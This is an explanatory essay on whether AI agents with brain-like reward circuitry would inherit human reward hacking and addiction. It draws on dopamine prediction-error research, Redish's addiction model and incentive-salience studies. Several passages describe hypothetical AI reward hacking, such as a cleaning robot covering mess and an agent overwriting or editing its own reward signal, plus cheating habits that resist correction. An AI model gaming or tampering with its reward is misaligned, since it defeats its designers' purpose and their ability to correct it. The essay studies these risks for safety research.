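# Would an AI with reward circuitry modeled on the brain inherit human reward hacking?

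## What reward does in brains and machines, and what a copy could take over

Reward is the quantity a learning system uses to work out which actions to repeat. In animals it comes from innate drives. For example, a hungry rat finds food rewarding, and any rat finds an electric shock punishing. In machines, a programmer writes a rule that assigns points, and the machine adjusts itself to collect more of them. Engineers call this reinforcement learning, and neuroscientists have borrowed its mathematics to describe what brains do.

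Some AI safety researchers want to find out what the human brain rewards and build AI agents along similar lines, hoping that the agents will have something like human compassion and restraint. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked on this for years. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he takes human social instincts as the starting point for an AI's motivations, but warns against copying them slavishly, because they give people bloodlust and teenage angst as well as kindness.

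Human reward systems also go wrong in other ways. People get addicted to drugs and crave things they no longer enjoy. Some people with electrodes in their brains have compulsively pressed a button to stimulate themselves. Would an AI with reward circuitry modeled on the brain's develop similar problems?

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an odd example of these failures, from an experiment in which the drug researcher Marian Fischman let cocaine users press either of two buttons for an intravenous infusion. One day, one button delivered saline and the other a dose of cocaine too low to produce pleasure, arousal or any detectable change in heart or circulation. The users said that both buttons were worthless and delivered saline, but they still pressed the cocaine button more. Fischman said they often insisted they had sampled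 the two equally, even though the session's data showed them choosing cocaine. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they believed was placebo, but not for actual placebo.

These people reported no enjoyment, and they did not report wanting the drug either. The case is extreme, because strong craving often accompanies relapse. But something in their brains kept directing their effort toward a reward they neither felt nor knew about. Whether an AI could end up in the same state depends on what that something was.

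### Reward, value and planning

Picture a commuter who walks past a new bakery at eight in the morning, hungry, and buys a cinnamon bun.

Her *reward function* is the innate rule that determines how much reward she receives for what happens. Sugar on her tongue produces more reward when her stomach is empty than after a full breakfast. The *reward signal* is the rule's output to her learning system at a given moment, which is high at the first bite and lower by the last.

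Her *value function* is her learned estimate of the reward that a situation or plan will lead to. On Monday, the street corner by the bakery means nothing to her, but by Friday, turning that corner makes her expect food. The estimate changes in response to the *prediction error*, which is the reward she got plus the reward she now expects, minus the reward she expected before.

Then roadworks close the street. The commuter has never walked either of the two detours, but she has a *world model*, a learned picture of how the neighborhood fits together, which lets her imagine both routes. She takes the one that goes past the bakery's side door.

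She chose the route using her value function, before she had received a bun or any reward. The reward function acts only after she bites into something, when it corrects the value function's estimate for next time. Byrnes emphasizes this order of events in *Reward Function Design* (2025). An agent that plans ahead acts on its learned estimate of reward, and that estimate is least reliable in the unfamiliar situations that inventive plans lead to.

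In the formal model used in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), the world is in some state S_t at time t, the agent takes an action A_t, and the next state follows with a probability that depends on both. Each state yields a reward R_t = R(S_t). A standard agent chooses its actions to maximize the expected sum R_1 + R_2 + … + R_m over m steps, and the value of a state is that expected sum counted from the state onward. The paper adds a distinction that the standard framework lacks. *Intended* reward is what would get the designer's task done if the agent pursued it, and *observed* reward is what the agent actually receives. Observed reward can differ from both intended reward and learned value.

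### Where this happens in the brain

Dopamine neurons sit in small clusters in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, and send long fibers forward. One main target is the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that lies deep in the front half of the brain. These neurons, the nucleus accumbens and related regions form the mesolimbic dopamine system, which appears in nearly every account of addiction. The amygdala, an almond-shaped cluster on each side of the brain, helps give emotional weight to *cues*, which are sights, sounds, places or thoughts that have come to predict a reward. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors bodily needs such as food, water and warmth. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, contains most of the world model.

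Byrnes divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum, which make up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. It learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It supplies the rewards, among other jobs, and evolution has more or less fixed its contents. In this view, a squirrel and a child have broadly similar learning machinery, but the squirrel learns to bury nuts and the child learns to talk because their steering subsystems reward different things.

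The steering subsystem registers sugar but has no representation of a bakery, so the commuter's cortex has to learn that bakeries lead to sugar. This makes it harder to explain the many human rewards that depend on abstract ideas, such as the shame of blundering in front of a scientist one admires. To explain them, Byrnes proposes a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns which patterns of thought tend to come just before a particular innate reaction, so a learned idea can come to trigger the circuit behind that reaction.

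Adam Marblestone, who sets out the theory sympathetically in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, calls it "far from validated in its details", but he does find support for it. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types lies in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had written the rewards there in many small, special-purpose circuits. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each supplying a different compartment of the fly's learning center. Both findings fit the theory, but a brain with plenty of innate structure in its cortex could show them too.

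Scientists disagree about whether the cortex has built-in motives or concepts. In the January 2026 revision of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, his series on artificial general intelligence that uses the brain's methods, Byrnes counts connectionist modelers such as Randall O'Reilly among his likely allies. His listed opponents are most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, and anyone who thinks that evolution "pretrained" the cortex. If the cortex does have built-in motives or concepts, an engineer who copies the hypothalamus's rewards will miss some of what drives human behavior.

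The mesolimbic system, the circuit most closely tied to addiction, spans both sides of Byrnes's border between the steering subsystem and the part of the brain that learns. Its dopamine neurons are in the brainstem, on the steering side, but much of their dopamine goes to the accumbens, on the learning side. An engineer who wants to copy only the steering subsystem still has to decide what to do about this circuit.

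### Reward hacking, wireheading and goal misgeneralization

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration of reward going wrong in a machine, a fictional office-cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess. The robot can earn this reward by cleaning the office, but also by shutting its eyes or covering the mess. *Reward hacking* means gaining high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The robot does this when it shuts its eyes, even though its reward function is working exactly as written.

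If the robot had access to the computer that calculates its reward, it would overwrite the result with the largest number the memory will hold. After that, nothing it saw or did would change its score. This is *wireheading*, the kind of reward hacking in which an agent triggers or alters its own reward signal directly. Amodei and colleagues point out that wireheading is hard to rule out entirely, because even a reward as abstract as the score in a board game has to exist somewhere physical, in a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent with a wide enough range of action could reach it.

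*Goal misgeneralization* can occur even when the reward is sound. Suppose a careful human inspector grades the robot's work, and in every office where it trains, the only thing on the floor is rubbish. The robot learns to value bare floors. When it is later sent to an architect's studio, it throws away the drawings spread out on the carpet. The inspector correctly gives it a terrible grade, but only after the drawings are gone. The robot's learned goal matched the reward in training but not in the new setting. Unlike the first two faults, in which the robot gets a high reward while the office suffers, this one gets it a low reward that it had no reason to expect.

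Researchers define these terms slightly differently. Byrnes treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking and notes that the meaning of "reward hacking" has drifted lately. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward process from gaming a reward function, and they count interfering with the reward function's inputs as tampering. Under their definition, a robot that shuts its eyes is tampering, though it isn't wireheading in the narrower sense because the reward calculation still runs unaltered on whatever the cameras supply.

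Applying the terms to people takes some care, because reward hacking presupposes a purpose and evolution does not literally have one. Still, it is fair to say that a taste for sugar helped our ancestors get enough energy. Someone who switches to a bun made with calorie-free sweetener gets the taste without the energy, which is a mild and mostly harmless reward hack. A drug or an electrode that acts directly on the reward circuit is closer to wireheading.

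Byrnes's human example of goal misgeneralization is a person who refuses to try an addictive drug for fear of getting hooked. Her reward function would score the drug as good, but her value function scores it as bad, and she acts on the value function. Some people with an addiction also change the reward itself. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid user may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. We admire these choices because we see them from the agent's side. A programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent that overrides its reward and then edits it, and would find it harder to predict what the agent will do next. Byrnes worries about machines having the same gap between reward and value that lets a person turn down heroin.

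"Human-style" reward hacking covers three things that people tend to treat as one. The first is compulsive wanting without liking. Robinson and Berridge use *wanting* for the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and action, which a person need not be conscious of. *Liking* is the pleasure of consuming the reward. The second is self-stimulation, which is wireheading in the plain sense, as when a rat presses a lever that sends current into its own brain. The third is addiction, in which urges persist despite dire consequences and often despite a sincere wish to quit. All three overlap in a heavy drug user, but they can occur separately, so an AI could be prone to one and immune to another. For example, Fischman's cocaine users wanted something that gave them almost nothing, whereas a wireheading agent gets a great deal of reward.

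### Four meanings of "modeled on the brain"

An engineer who says an AI is modeled on the brain might have copied the brain's reward function, its learning rule, the mechanism that turns learned value into an urge, or its physical exposure to drugs and electrodes. The engineer could copy any of these without the others, and each would bring different faults.

Byrnes is referring to the reward function. He says the source code of a future brain-like agent would have a "reward function slot" where its programmers could put anything they liked. In his 2026 notes, he would keep the rewards for friends' happiness and approval, but leave out the human rewards for seeing enemies suffer and for picking fights with them. Whether an AI inherits a loophole specific to one drive, as sweetener is to the taste for sugar, depends on whether engineers copy that drive.

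In the *Conclusion* to the same series, Byrnes treats how the brain's reinforcement learning works and what its reward function contains as more or less independent questions. An experimenter can study how a rat learns using only cheese and electric shocks, without a full list of what rats find rewarding. Byrnes has the impression that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on the learning and practically none directly on what the reward function contains. AI developers adopted something like the brain's learning rule long ago. Marblestone describes DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari games as partly an echo of dopamine-based learning. If drugs do their damage by corrupting prediction errors, then ordinary AI systems already share the vulnerable part, and modeling an agent more closely on the brain would add little to the danger.

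A textbook agent compares its value estimates and takes the action with the highest one. In people, according to Robinson and Berridge, the pull of a cue also depends on the state of the dopamine system at that moment, so stress, appetite or excitement can strengthen it. The BBC's *Doctors didn't warn women of 'risky sex' drug urges* describes a woman called Claire who took ropinirole, a drug that mimics dopamine, for restless legs. After a year or so she began leaving home in the early hours to look for sex with strangers, though part of her knew it was wrong. She does not say whether she enjoyed any of it. The urges vanished almost as soon as she stopped the drug. She probably didn't unlearn a set of values that quickly, so a temporary amplifier between value and action seems a better explanation, although the slow onset suggests that some more gradual change was also involved. An engineer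 could build an agent without such an amplifier, or could include one by accident by copying the whole dopamine system.

Physical access to the reward signal depends least on whether the design is brain-like. Cocaine works because it can get from the blood into the brain, so it would have no effect on a program. But a program may be more vulnerable in another way. People need drugs or surgery to reach their own dopamine neurons, while an agent that can write to the machine it runs on might be able to change its reward signal with a few commands. That depends on how its builders deploy it, and the same is true of an agent that doesn't resemble a brain.

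It is unclear which of these categories the cocaine users' behavior belongs in. Byrnes, writing about something else, describes the reward function itself as scoring an addictive drug as good, which would put the fault in what the brain rewards. Everitt and colleagues class pleasure-giving drugs with electrodes, as ways of raising reward directly, which makes it a fault of access. Robinson and Berridge would point to the mechanism behind wanting, since people kept returning to the button for a dose none of them could feel. On their account, an AI that copied only the brain's rewards would not inherit the users' problem.

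## Prediction-error learning and how drugs corrupt it

Fischman's cocaine users may have kept pressing because the drug inserted a false number into the calculation their brains used to learn which button was worth pressing. On this account, their innate rewards were working normally. Many AI systems learn by a version of the same calculation, so it matters how easily it can be corrupted.

### The temporal-difference error

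Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced temporal-difference learning in the 1980s as a method for machines. The agent stores a value V for each situation, and after each step it calculates the prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V(next) is the value of the situation it has reached, and V(now) is the value of the one it has just left. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent then adds a fraction of the error δ to the old value, so V(now) becomes V(now) + ηδ, where η is the learning rate.

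Suppose a tone sounds a second before a thirsty monkey gets a drop of juice. The juice is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the wait is short enough to ignore discounting. The first drop produces an error of 1, which raises the tone's value from 0 to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9, which raises the value to 0.19. After 20 drops the tone is worth 0.88, and after 50 it is worth more than 0.99, so the juice produces almost no error. The tone now produces an error of about 1 instead, because it comes without warning and raises the monkey's expectations from about 0 to about 1. If the juice then doesn't come, the error is about −1.

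Prediction error is distinct from pleasure. The neuroscientist David Redish gives the example of a soda machine in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021). Someone who pays for one can and gets two will be keener to use the machine again, and someone who gets nothing will be less keen. Someone who gets exactly one can has nothing to learn, but still enjoys the soda.

In the 1990s, neuroscientists found this pattern in the brain. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from single dopamine neurons in macaques, and in 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed how closely the recordings matched the equation. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) summarizes the results. Between 55 and 80 percent of the neurons fired faster after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. These neurons did not react to a reward that the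 monkey fully expected, and they slowed down when an expected reward failed to come. The other 20 to 45 percent did not follow this pattern, but few people were concerned about that at the time.

Dopamine firing could match an equation without the brain using that firing to learn. Stronger evidence that the brain does use it came from optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues switched on rats' dopamine neurons and got the rats to learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. Other researchers briefly silenced the neurons, which had the same effect as a disappointing reward. So an artificial burst of dopamine can stand in for a real prediction error, at least in rats, and some drugs might supply such a burst.

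### Redish's model of addiction

Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), worked out what would happen if they did. A natural reward stops producing an error once the agent has learned to expect it. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expects it. Redish therefore added a surge, D, that learning cannot cancel. Leaving aside a detail of how he discounts for delay, his equation is

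δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

The agent uses either the ordinary error plus the surge, D, or the surge alone, whichever is larger. The error therefore never falls below D, however high the value climbs.

If a drug has an ordinary reward of 1, a surge of 0.5 and no later reward, and the learning rate is 0.1, the first dose produces an error of 1.5 and raises the value from 0 to 0.15. The errors then shrink as the value rises, as they did with the juice. But once the value reaches 1, the ordinary error is zero and the surge is still 0.5, so the next dose adds 0.05, as does every dose after it. A hundred more doses take the value from 1 to 6, and the equation sets no upper limit.

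Compare a drug that simply delivers 0.5 more ordinary reward. Its value climbs toward 1.5 and levels off there, because 1.5 is what the agent gets. The two drugs look identical at first:

| Doses taken | Value with 0.5 of extra ordinary reward | Value with a surge of 0.5 that learning cannot cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 5.48 |
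| 200 | 1.50 | 10.48 |

Without the floor, the agent's expectation would rise only until the ordinary error reached −0.5, which would cancel the surge exactly, and the value would stop at 1.5. Redish assumes that the brain can't cancel the surge this way. He mentions that dopamine neurons slow down much less after a disappointment than they speed up after a pleasant surprise, which makes the assumption more plausible. A brain with such a limited downward signal might have trouble offsetting a large upward one, but this doesn't show that it can never do so.

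In Redish's simulations, a surge of just 0.025, a fortieth of the drug's ordinary reward, was enough to shift the agent's choices over hundreds of actions. An agent with more drug experience needed a larger alternative reward to switch away from the drug, and raising the price reduced its drug-taking only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of ordinary rewards. Real users also respond to prices and alternatives. People offered a choice between cocaine and money take less cocaine as the sum goes up, and Redish suggests that this is why treatment programs that reward abstinence with vouchers have some success. His model implies that vouchers should work best early on.

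Redish's model lets a drug's value grow without bound, but he thought it "highly unlikely" that this really happens, since the brain adapts to repeated drug use. He tried a version in which each dose made dopamine 1 percent less effective. All the values stayed finite, and the simulated agents behaved much as before. With the numbers in the worked example, that change would cap the drug's value at about 5.4.

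This could explain the behavior of Fischman's users. If the weak dose raised their dopamine at all, it could have increased the value of the cocaine button without producing any feeling. Redish compares his value function to Robinson and Berridge's wanting rather than to liking, so the two accounts are close here. But they differ on what goes wrong, because in Redish's model the user has learned a false value and no separate amplifier is needed.

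### What the tests did to the model

One of Redish's testable predictions was that an experienced user should get two bursts of dopamine, one from the cue and another from the drug, whereas an expected natural reward should produce only the burst from the cue. In 2009, Brandon Aragona and colleagues found both bursts, but the one from the cue was in the core of the nucleus accumbens and the one from the drug was in its shell. This only partly supported Redish's model, because its equation has a single error signal.

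His riskiest prediction concerned blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. When a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone is then added to the light, the rat learns little about the tone. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error left to learn from. But if the reward is a drug that always produces an error, blocking should fail and the rat should learn about the tone anyway.

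Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, ran this test in rats with cocaine, the drug on which Redish had based his assumptions. Blocking occurred normally, so the rats did not behave as though cocaine were always better than expected.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, thought that cocaine might be the wrong drug to test. Cocaine slows the removal of released dopamine but reduces the neurons' firing. Nicotine makes them fire in bursts, which is closer to what the equation requires. They gave 134 rats either food or nicotine, trained them on one cue for ten days, and then added a second cue for four days. Afterward, they gave the rats one lever that turned on the second cue and another that did nothing, and measured the share of presses that went to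 the first lever.

With food, rats made 59 percent of their presses on the working lever if the first cue already predicted the reward, and 69 percent if they had no such cue, which is blocking. With nicotine, the figures were 57 and 55 percent, so there was no sign of blocking. But neither nicotine group pressed for the added cue reliably more than chance, so there was also little sign that the rats had learned about it. Without that learning, the experiment can't show that blocking failed.

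The support for Redish's model comes from the seven nicotine rats that had responded most strongly to the first cue. They made 91 percent of their presses for the first cue and 74 percent for the added one, a drop that Jaffe and colleagues did not find statistically significant. Eight comparable food rats fell from 92 to 66 percent, which was significant. But the nicotine rats' 74 percent isn't far from the food rats' 66, and with seven animals a sizable drop can easily miss significance. Redish's 2021 chapter describes the result as exactly what his model predicted, and adds that most of the rats showed normal blocking with nicotine. I think that description is too strong, because the data are compatible with the model in a few rats and provide little evidence about the rest.

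A 2010 experiment by Katherine Marks and colleagues went against the model more plainly. They trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and cut the dose on the other. In Redish's equation, every dose adds value, so the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the results did not fit this prediction.

Redish replies that most animals that take drugs never become addicted. They take less when the drug becomes harder to get, and only a minority, about the same proportion as among people, will do almost anything for it. He suggests that his equation might describe that minority, while the rest take enough cocaine to maintain a certain level in the body and then stop. This is reasonable, but it makes the model much harder to refute, because its defenders can always answer a finding of normal blocking by saying that the rats weren't addicted.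 Researchers could avoid this problem by first identifying the addicted rats by some independent measure and then testing them for blocking. When Redish wrote his chapter, nobody knew whether such rats would show normal blocking.

Assigning a drug a single value is also a problem. Rats will press a lever many more times for cocaine than for saccharin, but Serge Ahmed's laboratory found that the same rats reliably chose saccharin when they could have either. Redish thinks the two tests draw on different decision systems in the brain, one that repeats well-practiced actions and another that compares outcomes. If so, a rat could overvalue cocaine in one system but not the other.

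By 2008, Redish had stopped treating the surge as the general explanation of addiction. *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) describes it as one of several ways decision-making can fail. A teenager may smoke because he falsely believes it makes him attractive. Someone who barely cares about next year may take a drug knowing all the facts. Neither mistake requires a corrupted prediction error, and an AI could make either one without anything resembling a drug.

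Cocaine may also damage the learning process more broadly. Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* reports a study in which people with cocaine addiction had weaker prediction-error signals than normal in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, and in the orbitofrontal cortex. It is unclear from the study's summary whether the weak signals came before the addiction or after it. If long drug use weakens these signals, a program given a false surge would reproduce only part of what happens to a human user, because Redish's equation leaves the ordinary part of the error intact.

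### Addicting an artificial agent

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set out to apply Redish's model to a machine. They used the video game Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid, grows when it eats, and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The grid was eight cells by eight, and the snake started four cells long. An ordinary seed was worth 20 points and added one cell. They added a "drug" fruit that could be worth more points but made the snake grow faster, so it would soon run out of room.

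The agents learned by Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that stores a value for each action in each situation. In one version of the game the fruit did nothing. In another it gave 30 points and added four cells, and in the last it gave 120 points and added eight. The researchers trained agents 20 times on each version, for up to 22,000 iterations, and ran 100 test games.

Agents that trained with the inert fruit scored best. The others settled at lower scores and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, although the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues conclude that addictive wireheading is feasible in reinforcement learning agents.

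The experiment doesn't support that conclusion very well, because it left out the surge. The fruit's points were ordinary reward, so the agent could learn to expect them, and the error would shrink to zero as it does with juice. The fruit only offered points now in exchange for fewer points later. The agents discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, which makes a point ten steps away worth about 0.35 of a point today. With discounting that steep, eating the fruit might have been the correct choice. The lower scores might also have come from a harder game, since a snake that grows by eight cells at a time is difficult to steer.

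The paper's theory also has a problem. Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition that would guarantee addictive behavior, which is that (k − 1)/γ must be greater than 60, where k is how many times as much the fruit is worth as a seed. They say that their last version satisfies this condition, but with k = 6 the left side is about 5.6. The fruit would have to be worth more than 55 seeds to satisfy it. Another condition requires the fruit to give less value per cell of growth than seeds do, so one fruit would then have to add more than 55 cells to the snake, which would nearly fill the board.

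Redish's model would be easy to test in a machine. A programmer would add the floor to the line of code that calculates the error, and the value of the fruit would climb for as long as the agent kept eating it. But that would mostly confirm the arithmetic. It would be harder to find out whether a surge like that could get into a system whose programmer never put it there.

### The dispute over what dopamine signals

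All of this assumes that dopamine signals errors in predicting reward. Dudhabhate and Costa call this basic finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience, and the pattern is clearest in the mesolimbic system. But they also think the field is probably moving toward a theory that will either substantially improve the temporal-difference account or abandon it. Several recent experiments show why, and each would change what an engineer has to copy from the brain.

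Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a port on one side when they heard mostly low tones and to a port on the other side when they heard mostly high ones. In the ventral striatum, dopamine tracked reward, as the standard theory predicts. In the tail of the striatum, farther back, it tracked the mouse's movements and did not depend on the size of the reward. This movement signal shrank as the mice got used to making a particular movement after a particular sound, and the signal grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. It looked like the difference between the action the mouse took and the action its brain had predicted.

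The researchers then stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum while the mice were choosing. The mice became more likely to repeat the same choice after the same sound, so repetition alone was strengthening the habit. According to the team's computer model, this signal alone can't teach an animal to seek reward, but it can stabilize a choice that reward has already established.

Someone copying the brain would need to add a separate learning rule that strengthens repeated actions, which would create a new risk. Suppose an agent finds a way to cheat on its task and does so a few thousand times before its programmers fix the reward. Under temporal-difference learning, the value the agent assigns to cheating falls as soon as it tries cheating again and gets nothing. The separate rule would still strengthen the cheating each time the agent repeated it. This could make bad behavior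 slower to train out, though it would fall short of addiction because the agent need not overvalue anything.

Dopamine in the accumbens itself also responds to events with no reward in them. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, exposed rats to pairs of neutral cues, with cue A always coming before B and C before D. At first, all four cues set off similar bursts of dopamine. The bursts faded with repetition, faster for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C. When the researchers then reversed the order in a separate group of five rats, B and D came as a surprise and the response to them returned at once. (Kauê Costa is also an author of the review.)

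Novelty can't easily explain that last result, since the rats had already met B and D many times. If dopamine carries errors about what will happen next as well as about reward, then a single δ is too simple. An engineer would need many error signals, some of which update the agent's world model. A drug-like surge could then also teach the agent false connections between events. Some researchers explain schizophrenia similarly, as the result of spurious associations created by misplaced prediction errors, but that theory is still disputed.

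The most direct challenge to the equation concerns the learning rate. In the worked example it was 0.1, a number chosen for convenience, and engineers usually set it by trial and error. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that in mice the learning rate depends on the time between rewards. They played a quarter-second tone before giving thirsty mice a drop of sugar water. One group waited a minute between trials and needed 94 trials on average to learn what the tone meant. The other group waited ten minutes and needed only 8.8. Both groups took about an hour and a half to learn. The dopamine response to the tone showed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

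Spacing is known to help memory, but an exact tenfold trade-off is surprising. It means nine out of ten rewards in the group rewarded more often taught the mice nothing extra. Burke and colleagues explain this with a rival model in which the brain learns backward from the reward. When a reward arrives, the brain updates its estimate of how reliably a given cue comes before it.

The simplest change to the old equation would be to make the learning rate proportional to the time since the last reward. If the scaling holds for drugs, a user who takes ten times as many doses in a week would end the week with roughly the same value for the drug, because each dose would add a tenth as much to that value. Frequent use would then no longer speed up addiction through the mechanism in Redish's model. Adopting the backward-looking model would mean replacing the equation entirely, and someone would have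 to work out how drugs affect the new model.

### Whether the rule needs an outside push

Despite these findings, an ordinary temporal-difference agent that receives steady, ordinary rewards still learns to estimate them accurately. An AI that found a trick worth a million points would come to value it at a million points, which could make the AI very hard to distract. If the points stopped, its prediction errors would turn negative and the value would fall. In Redish's model, by contrast, the value rises above anything the agent has ever received. This requires an input added directly to the prediction error, δ, after the expected value has been subtracted, so expectation can't cancel it.

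Drugs may provide that input in brains, though the blocking experiments cast doubt on whether cocaine does. An ordinary AI system has no equivalent unless a programmer writes one, a bug creates one, or the agent gains access to the code that trains it. So the AI systems that already use the rule have not inherited drug addiction just by using it.

Gambling complicates this account because gamblers can lose control without taking a drug. In 2007, Redish and colleagues proposed a way the learning process itself could cause this. Most models give the agent a fixed list of situations, but real animals have to work out which situation they are in. In the simulation, a win raised the value of the current situation, while a loss could lead the agent to classify the situation as a different one, leaving the original's value high. A gambler does something similar when he explains a loss by saying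 that the machine was cold or that he sat at the wrong table. The simulated agents were especially vulnerable to near-misses and surprising wins, and people with gambling problems tend to have had a big win in their past.

Copying the dopamine neurons too closely might have a similar effect. If their small response to disappointment means that the agent learns less from losses than from wins, it will overvalue a gamble. An agent that learned five times as fast from wins as from losses would value a 50% chance of winning 1 point at 0.83, when it is worth 0.5 on average. Unlike the value of Redish's drug, this value can't grow without limit, because it can never exceed the 1 point that a win gives. But the agent would overvalue the gamble even without a drug or access to the error signal.

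## How wanting comes apart from liking

Redish's surge corrupts what an agent has learned. Robinson and Berridge think that addiction mainly involves wanting, which can be strong even when someone knows that a drug will be disappointing. They call this kind of wanting *incentive salience* and distinguish it from ordinary, deliberate desire, in which a person expects something to be good and decides to get it.

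To show that wanting and liking are separate, an experimenter has to change one without changing the other, which means measuring both. Wanting is fairly easy to measure from how much an animal eats or how often it presses a lever. Liking is harder to measure because a rat can't report whether it enjoyed the sugar it ate.

### Reading liking from the face

Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used these reactions to measure how much rats liked a taste. They fitted each rat with a thin tube that opened into its mouth and ran a milliliter of sugar water or bitter quinine through it over a minute, so the rat tasted the liquid whether or not it would have chosen to drink. A mirror under the transparent floor reflected the rat's face into a video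 camera.

The researchers then went through the video in slow motion, sometimes frame by frame. They counted tongue protrusions and paw licks as signs of liking, and gapes, chin rubs and flailing forelimbs as signs of disgust.

A rat's brainstem can produce these faces by itself, but in an intact rat they reflect, at least in part, an evaluation that the forebrain makes. A rat that falls ill after tasting something sweet will later gape at the same taste, but not if its brainstem has lost its connection to the forebrain. The method can't show whether the rat consciously feels pleasure.

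### Rats and people with less dopamine

In the 1980s, the leading theory was that dopamine produces pleasure. Roy Wise, who developed the idea and later withdrew it, proposed that blocking dopamine takes the enjoyment out of food, sex and drugs. This seemed to explain why rats that lose nearly all their dopamine will starve to death with food in front of them, even though they can still walk, chew and swallow. If Wise's theory is right, these rats should also stop licking their lips when they taste sugar.

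Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. They aimed at a point where the fibers to the accumbens run close to those that supply the neostriatum, the larger, upper part of the striatum. Two rats died, and four began eating again within about a week. Twelve refused all food for all 17 days of the study, and the researchers kept them alive by tube-feeding. They reported results only for these 12, to test whether liking survived the loss of wanting.

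The dopamine-depleted rats reacted to sugar as often as healthy rats, and they reacted more to a strong solution than to a weak one. Robinson and Berridge's later review describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of their dopamine in both the neostriatum and the accumbens, the region more closely tied to addiction, but most of the 12 had not lost that much. Eight had lost more than 98 percent from the neostriatum but an average of only 85 percent from the accumbens. Only three had lost about 99 percent from both, and they still showed normal liking. Three rats is a very small group, but if dopamine produced the pleasure of sweetness, losing 99 percent of it should have had an obvious effect.

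The neuroscientist Jane Stewart had suggested another explanation for such results. The toxin may have abolished pleasure in the forebrain but also cut the forebrain's control over the face, leaving only brainstem reflexes. To test this, Berridge and Robinson gave the rats a new, pleasant taste followed by lithium chloride, which made them ill. The rats later showed disgust at that taste, as healthy rats did, so the forebrain was still controlling their faces. This result also fits poorly with the theory that dopamine prediction errors drive all learning about reward, since these rats learned a new dislike with very little dopamine.

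Increasing dopamine increased wanting without increasing liking. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that rats ate avidly while an electrode stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, but their facial reactions showed no more liking and, if anything, more disgust. The electrode excited many systems besides dopamine, so drugs that mimic or release dopamine give more specific evidence. These drugs can make rats pursue food harder without increasing their positive reactions to its taste.

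People can report both wanting and liking, so human studies provide a useful check. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) summarizes experiments in which volunteers took drugs that block dopamine receptors or ate diets that lower dopamine release. They enjoyed food, cocaine or heroin as much as before, but had less desire for more. Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, also rate milkshakes as highly as other people do. None of these people had lost as much dopamine as the most depleted rats, so the human evidence alone can't rule out that pleasure needs a little dopamine. Together with the rat experiments, though, it makes a strong case that dopamine matters much more for wanting than for liking.

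### How bodily need changes the pull of a cue

Wanting also depends on the state of the body. Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces this idea to two psychologists. In the 1970s, Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the attraction of the reward it predicts. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that the cue, like the reward, becomes more attractive as bodily need increases.

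Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into mathematics. They start from the temporal-difference value of a cue, r + γV(next), and adjust the reward r by a number κ (kappa), which represents the current state of the body. They propose two forms:

motivational value = κr + γV(next)

motivational value = (r + log κ) + γV(next)

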